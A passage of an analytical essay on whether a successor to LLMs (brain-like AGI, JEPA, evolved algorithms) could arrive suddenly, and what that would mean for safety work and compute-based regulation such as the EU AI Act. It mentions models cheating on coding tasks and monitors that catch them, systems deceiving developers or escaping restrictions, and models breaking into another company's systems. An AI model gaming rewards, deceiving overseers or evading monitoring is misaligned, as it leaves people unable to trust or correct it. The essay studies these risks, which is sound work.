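A new method would need similar refinements, and researchers would have to find the settings that work at each size. If it ran well on existing chips, a fair guess is that it would take one to three years to go from a convincing small demonstration to a leading system. If it didn't, waiting for suitable chips could add several more years.

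Laboratories also have to be willing to try a new technique. Alexander thinks they won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep getting better with more computation. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they test proposals they already have, and then progress at about the old rate. In that case, the change of paradigm would hardly show in a graph of AI ability.

### Byrnes's forecast

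Byrnes and Alexander roughly agree about when the next paradigm will arrive. In 2025, Byrnes expected it in "probably 5 to 25 years", while stressing that nobody knows. They disagree completely about what happens after that. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that a new kind of AI will go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

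He guesses that one gaming graphics card will be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so training the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. A gaming card that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about two years, somewhat longer than the "many months" he allows.

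He also thinks the new AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to get from first doing anything impressive to superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run would reach both points within the same week. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters in which LLMs need millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

The forecast rests partly on Byrnes's argument from the cortex that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and partly on a difference in how the two kinds of AI would learn. LLMs imitate human text, so they become useful early, but Byrnes thinks imitation is naturally limited to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its abilities from scratch. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one to copy, which an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not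 do. Byrnes infers that whatever could stop a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work, so the hard problems would be solved by the time it was useful.

Byrnes's analogy is AlphaZero, which started from random play. It took a lot of work to get it to the level of a skilled person, but very little more to get it far beyond that. He adds that researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

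### Whether a weak version would come first

A reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* argues that people will build a poor version of the new method before a good one. They may combine it with LLMs, which would make it part of existing trends, and they will first get it to work by spending heavily. On this view, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody will use a large data centre to train a less efficient system that can do much of the work of AI research.

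The reply adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet reaching today's models took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took years to improve from decent amateur to world champion level. The reply estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to become strongly superhuman as it did to become a skilled player.

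If Byrnes is right about the graphics card, those last figures support his case more than his critic's. If human-level AI requires a $100 million training run, 300 times as much computation would cost $30 billion, and the next step will be slow. If it requires one gaming card, the next step requires 300 of them, which a university department could buy. Much of the dispute about suddenness therefore depends on how much computation the first human-level system will need.

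Byrnes expects weak versions to exist, but to look like an obscure subfield with a few commercial uses, which hardly anyone takes for a path to AGI. The history of AI includes both quick adoption and long obscurity. Language researchers adopted the transformer within two years, while convolutional networks were used to read cheques for over a decade while most of the field remained unpersuaded. But convolutional networks don't fit his forecast very well, because their improvement after 2012 took several years and the work of thousands of people, far more than 30 person-years.

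### How often technologies jump

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely leap forward suddenly when they could have done so many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a more systematic count. It looked at 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came. For example, if a record stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

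By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. These larger jumps occurred in 12 of the trends and made up about 1.4% of new data points. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

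Whether a jump appears depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but there was no clear jump in energy per dollar. Byrnes's forecast is largely about ability per unit of computation. That ratio could jump while the ability of the best AI barely changed, because the new system would start out less capable than LLMs.

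Two of the trends come from AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years' progress. The ratings of chess programs rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, though the list didn't include AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released. The other trend was the error rate in the ImageNet contest, where AlexNet's result was less than ten years early. That finding is weak because the researchers had only two previous years of results to establish the trend. Still, a neglected school took over image recognition in 2012 without a jump that met the ten-year threshold. Steady progress is therefore poor evidence that the leading school will keep its lead.

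AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rates the chance of a large jump as "quite low" when nothing special is known about the technology. It finds the arguments for treating AGI as an exception unconvincing, "but not decisively so". That qualification is fair to Byrnes, whose case depends on an algorithm that nobody can examine yet.

### Gains that appear only at scale

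Research on older improvements gives some idea of how a new method might look early on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper expresses gains as multipliers, so a new method that reaches a given loss with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10.

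They removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements gave a gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times, far below 22,000.

Most of the difference seems to come from gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. This may partly explain why *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) could only narrow the transformer's value to a factor between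 3 and 46. Gundlach and colleagues never trained a network with more than 29 million parameters, so their larger figures depend on the trend continuing far beyond their data.

If the next method behaves similarly, people will find it hard to recognise. Suppose a new design needs half the computation of a transformer in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. A researcher with one graphics card would measure a twofold advantage, which many forgotten papers have also reported. After five tenfold increases, the advantage would be 64-fold. The transformer's developers took several years to scale up that far because they had to build the computers as they went. A company that already owns the computers could do it in months, and the improvement would look sudden to everyone outside the company.

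These results suggest that a surprise is more likely to come from a large laboratory than from a basement. They are also some evidence against the idea that a single graphics card would be enough for training, because learning at that scale improved much less between 2012 and 2023 than most people had assumed. Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same kind of evidence. Because LSTMs and transformers follow different curves, he expects a truly different algorithm to follow yet another. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that LLMs have kept improving for so long because they depend on data and computation, and that brain-like AGI would not share this dependence. His reply is coherent, since children do learn from little data, but it assumes that engineers can get the same efficiency from a graphics card.

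### AI systems as inventors

Alexander expects AI systems to speed up the search for a new paradigm. Byrnes expects them to be useful in the way that a software library is useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much research work the company's coding agents can already do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI gives these estimates for tasks completed without human help:

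| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development.

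Inventing a learning algorithm may take years, unlike a task of four to eight hours, and nobody can tell after one afternoon whether it is going well. The figures matter indirectly, because agents that can run experiments unaided let the same number of people test more ideas. Most new ideas in AI fail, and researchers spend much of their time finding that out, so such agents should shorten the wait for a new technique even if every important idea still comes from a person.

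Machines have also designed parts of learning systems. In 2020, Google's AutoML-Zero project evolved learning programs out of basic mathematical operations such as addition and multiplication. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, which people had developed decades earlier. In 2023, another automated search at Google produced Lion, a rule for adjusting weights that needs less memory than the usual one and often works better.

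In the most impressive case, Google DeepMind published a reinforcement learning rule in 2025 that a machine had discovered from the experience of many simulated agents. The rule beat every human-designed rule on the standard set of Atari games, and did well on games that weren't used to discover it. This is close to the part of Jeff Clune's plan that the Darwin Gödel Machine left out, a search for the learning algorithm itself.

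In all these cases, people decided what counted as success and which pieces the search could combine. Like AlphaEvolve, the searches relied on a score that a computer could calculate quickly. These searches are good evidence that machines can improve a training rule or a network design, but so far none has produced a replacement for learned weights, or even for the transformer.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Byrnes's analogy

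Byrnes compared the undiscovered algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found when he wrote. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several independent programs had checked all 17 million lines of code.

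The reasoning behind the comparison still holds. A proof was possible all along, although generations of mathematicians failed to find one, and a better learning algorithm could likewise be possible but undiscovered.

The proof weakens Byrnes's claim that LLMs will only ever be tools in such a search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is something a software library does not provide. Byrnes has said that he would hardly care if LLMs did find the next paradigm, because his concern is the world that follows. It should still affect his dates, since a forecast of up to 25 years looks long if LLMs can help with the hardest step.

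The proof also came with little warning. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a new result about prime numbers along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By Lindy's Law, a 167-year-old problem then had about a 1 in 670 chance of being solved within three months. The proof illustrates the weakness of a rule that ignores new tools, although one success doesn't refute a probability.

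Byrnes had also suggested that the proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight, as he expects the core of intelligence to be. The only proof so far is inelegant. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages. Someone may still find a short proof, but for now the example suggests that AI can reach a result by a route no person would have had the patience to follow. An AI might find a learning algorithm in the same way, and its discoverers might not understand why it worked.

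A more serious weakness of the analogy is that a new algorithm's potential is harder to check than a proof. Lean can confirm a proof of any length, but no program can confirm that a promising toy algorithm will become generally intelligent if scaled up. The comparison of LSTMs with transformers suggests that small tests can mislead. An AI looking for the next paradigm would therefore have to use a lot of computation to test each serious candidate, and would get answers much more slowly than Claude did.

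### Surprises from hardware

A new kind of computer could also displace today's leading AI techniques, and quantum computing is the usual candidate. Quantum computers have an enormous advantage on a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage for training a large neural network.

A quantum method that Lov Grover published in 1996 can search a long list of candidates in about the square root of the usual number of steps. Suppose there are 10²⁴ candidate programs and testing one takes a single step. The quantum computer needs 10¹² steps, which take almost four months at 100,000 steps per second. A million AI chips that each test 10¹⁵ candidates per second finish in 17 minutes. In 2023 Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer compared a future quantum computer, under optimistic assumptions, with a single graphics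 processor and similarly concluded that a square-root advantage is too small to be practical. They also concluded that quantum computers are too slow at reading large amounts of data, which LLM training requires.

An unexpected advance in ordinary chips is more likely to matter. A chip that computed inside its memory would avoid much of the time and energy spent moving data, and could make training far cheaper. At first, it would probably speed up methods already published, as graphics processors did for convolutional networks.

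## What would an unforeseen architecture change for AI safety and regulation?

If any of these surprises occurred, safety researchers and regulators would face it having prepared mainly for LLMs. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has concentrated on existing systems. Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for this focus in 2016, before LLMs existed.

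### The case for studying known methods

Christiano argued that researchers might build what he called prosaic AGI by applying far more computation to methods they already had, such as neural networks trained by reward. Nobody knew how to make such a system safe. If a very capable one ran an automated company and was rewarded for profit, it might learn to make cheaper goods, but it might also learn to manipulate officials and extort rivals, because these raise profits too. Researchers could already write the training program, so they could start on this problem at once and should not wait to learn the final design.

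The argument holds even if prosaic AGI is unlikely. Christiano put its chance at more than 10%, and he also estimated how much not knowing the design could slow safety research. Suppose the most likely design has a probability of 40%, and every design needs completely different safety work. If everyone works on the most likely design, 40% of the effort will be useful on average. If researchers knew the design in advance, all of it would be useful, so not knowing slows the work by a factor of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5.

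An average of 40% here means a 60% chance that none of the work is useful, which is a serious risk if there is only one attempt. The limit also assumes that someone can describe the most likely design. Nobody can work directly on a technique that nobody has thought of, however likely one is to appear.

Christiano answered that AGI's safety problems overlap with those of present systems, because any AGI will probably share techniques with them. His argument is convincing for problems that come from learning from reward. Silver and Sutton's agents and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would both learn this way, so the problem of the profit-seeking company would arise for them too.

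If AGI will probably but not certainly be prosaic, some researchers should still prepare for other architectures. One simple rule assumes that each doubling of the number of people working on a design adds the same benefit, multiplied by the chance that the design matters. Under this rule, each design's share of researchers should equal its probability, so if there is a 75% chance that AGI will be based on LLMs, a quarter of researchers should work on other designs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Giving other designs 5% of researchers would be right only if that work were about a sixth as valuable as work on LLMs. It may well be less valuable, since there is no finished system to experiment on, but a sixth seems low.

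### Byrnes's objection and the reply

Byrnes thinks most of the field is preparing for LLMs, the less dangerous system. He expects their successor to be much more capable and much more likely to deceive its developers. He also expects it to improve so suddenly that nobody will have time to develop safeguards afterwards. Alignment methods and test procedures would therefore have to be ready while the new approach still looked like an obscure subfield. But he accepts that he could be wrong about LLMs, and he doesn't want to discourage people from preparing for superintelligent LLMs.

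The usual argument for safety work on present systems is that they need it even if a new architecture may replace them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without needing a new architecture. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. LLM agents also do a growing share of AI research, so the developers of a successor to LLMs may have to rely on code and test results that LLMs produced.

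This reply justifies doing a lot of work on LLMs, but it doesn't justify leaving such a small share for everything else. How much the work on LLMs would help with a successor architecture depends on which of today's safeguards would still function.

### What today's safeguards depend on

Developers can monitor an LLM partly by reading its reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught about 95% of two kinds of cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions caught about 60%. This safeguard depends on the model reasoning in words, and even a small design change could end that. In December 2024, researchers at Meta and their colleagues described Coconut, an LLM that feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning each step into text. Coconut is still a transformer, so developers could lose readable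 reasoning without leaving the LLM school. LeCun's JEPA would go further, because it plans with embeddings, which contain no sentences for a monitor to read.

LLMs also learn a great deal about human values from text. If someone asks a household agent to clear the table quickly, an LLM can infer that the plates should not go in the bin. That knowledge doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model can understand a request and still cheat to get a higher reward. But an agent that learned without human text, like the "superlearner" that Silver's company wants to build, would have to acquire that knowledge another way.

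In brain-like AGI, programmers would have to write a reward function that makes the system care about people, and nobody knows how. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests looking for the answer in the brain, where a mostly hardwired steering system sets the goals and reward signals for the part that learns. If neuroscientists learned how that system produces kindness, engineers might be able to copy it.

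Researchers use interpretability tools to find meaning in a network's internal numbers. Some tools trace attention, so they apply only to transformers, but many need only layers of numbers. In 2024, researchers at Northeastern University tried several of these tools on Mamba, a recurrent network. They could locate and edit facts much as they could in a transformer, although they had to adapt the method that traces attention. A new network design might therefore set interpretability back by months without making it useless.

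Continual learning would be a bigger problem, because a map of the network could be wrong within days. A summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists continual learning among the unsolved obstacles to relying on interpretability alone. Tests before release have the same weakness because, as Byrnes points out, a system that keeps learning may later work out something it didn't understand during the test.

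Finally, governments can supervise the leading developers because there are few of them and they need huge data centres. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each safeguard would work if AGI came from another school.

| Basis of AGI | Readable reasoning | Values from text | Interpretability tools | Need for large data centres | Tests of a fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic programs | Kept, if the programs are short | Lost | Hardly needed | Unclear | Kept |
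| Learning from experience | Lost | Lost, if there is no text training | Partly kept | Unclear | Lost |
| World models such as JEPA | Lost | Mostly lost | Partly kept | Probably kept | Kept, unless learning continues |
| Hybrids built around an LLM | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept |
| Brain-like AGI | Lost | Mostly lost | Partly kept at best | Lost, if Byrnes is right | Lost |
| Brain emulation | Lost | Replaced by the values of the person copied | Mostly lost | Kept | Lost |
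| Evolved learning algorithm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Kept during the search | Unknown |

The actual successor may differ less from LLMs than most of the designs in these rows. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI designs to an evolutionary tree, where the question is how recent an ancestor AGI and LLMs will share. Alexander expects them to share at least neural networks, and probably deep learning. Interpretability tools that work on any network of learned weights need only that older ancestor, so they have a fair chance of surviving. Readable reasoning and values learned from text depend on much newer developments and would be easier to lose. Developers might keep both by combining the new method with an LLM, but they would have to check that the LLM's words still described what the rest of the system was doing.

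### Computation as a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. This second threshold was still in force on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

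Computation is only a stand-in for ability. The guidelines call it an imperfect one, but developers can estimate it easily, and they can do so before training starts. For an ordinary LLM, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens:

6 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 7.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A method that achieved as much with a thousandth of the computation would need 2.5 × 10²¹. Starting from GPT-4, Byrnes forecasts about 2 × 10²².

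| Training run | Operations | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 times below | 25 times above |
| A thousandth of PaLM | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4,000 times below | 40 times below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times above | 200 times above |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 500 times below | 5 times below |

In either case, the new system would fall below both thresholds. But an early version might be about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, according to the reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* that predicts weaker versions will come first. If the efficient version needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, the early one would need 2 × 10²⁵, twice the systemic-risk threshold. The law could then cover the first version but not its more efficient successors, though regulators would at least have had a warning.

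### Other triggers in the law

The EU rules consider a model's capabilities as well as its computation. Under the guidelines, a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well. A general-purpose model also legally poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however little computation it used. The European Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include how well the model learns new tasks, and the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. As written, these criteria fit brain-like AGI very well.

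According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model qualifies or they know that it will. But under the guidelines, only computation thresholds trigger this duty until the Commission adds other tests. A small company with an extremely capable model below those thresholds could therefore have all the other duties of a leading developer without having to notify the Commission, which might not find out about the model.

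The Act may not cover a system that nobody sells. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and Byrnes expects the new AI to become superintelligent before anyone releases it. Andrš, however, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. This uncertainty matters more for an unforeseen architecture than for LLMs, because LLM developers have to sell access to pay for their data centres.

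The political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the most advanced LLMs, but an efficient new architecture would then fall even further below it. *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble (European Commission) calls for adjustments to reflect better algorithms, which could equally mean lowering the threshold, but a single number cannot be raised for LLMs and also lowered for more efficient systems.

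The United States relies on computation even more. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that trained brain-like AGI with 2 × 10²² operations would use only 1/5,000 of the threshold, and its revenue would probably be too low as well. The law has no separate threshold based on what a model can do, but it requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027.

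Congress may replace the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override them for three years and that a safety group criticized for doing too little about advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care could in principle apply to any architecture, but whether it would apply to a small laboratory depends on which firms the final law covers.

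### Ways to hedge

Some safety measures work whatever an AI system's architecture. A bank can limit an agent's spending to €100 a day and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them, whether or not the agent is a transformer. But a tightly restricted agent is less useful, and a system much better than people at finding security flaws may escape the restrictions. Theoretical work on goals and rewards can also avoid assuming a design, but without a working system to test their ideas on, researchers can go wrong for years without noticing. The measures of success may also need to change. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that the dominant vision of AGI has to evolve, and with it the expectations and metrics for safety.

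Funders could instead support a small safety team for each rival school. Most of these teams would study a design that nobody ends up using, and experienced researchers are scarce. The waste would be smallest for problems that several schools share. Reward design is probably the best one to study, because it matters for brain-like AGI, agents that learn from experience and today's commercial LLMs.

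Monitoring small-scale research would cost little at first, because a few specialists could read new papers and look for methods whose advantage grows with scale. They would raise many false alarms, as Khanbayov and Kurban did when they tried to predict which AI topics would take off. To identify the real advances, the specialists would have to test the methods with more computation, which would mean doing some of the inventors' work for them.

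Controlling such research would be harder still. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train the new AI once the method is known, and he thinks it is hopeless to regulate people who publish toy models online. He notes that when the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions failed in court.

Rules tied to measured ability would deal most directly with a new method that needs little computing power. The EU already has the powers to enforce such rules. Since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, require safety measures, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. But testing takes skilled people, and the evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according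 to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A system also can't be tested until it exists, which may be late if it is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

A sensible compromise would keep the computation threshold as an early warning and add a second trigger for notification, such as a high score on agreed tests. The Commission can make this change through a delegated act, without a new law. A developer could avoid the second trigger by not running the tests, so the rule would need either compulsory testing, which would burden many harmless small firms, or protection for employees who report a model.

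All these hedges draw attention to alternatives to LLMs, which may speed up their development. Byrnes similarly worries that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of campaigns against AGI, because those campaigns mostly criticise LLMs. Many already describe their work as safer or more controllable, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it.

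The objection is weak for well-known schools. Investors already back LeCun's and Silver's companies heavily, so they will learn little from a safety paper that mentions world models. The objection is much stronger against publishing a technical detail that makes a neglected method work. A safety team that found such a detail while studying a small brain-like model would have good reason to show it only to a few trusted colleagues, even though fewer people could then check the team's work.
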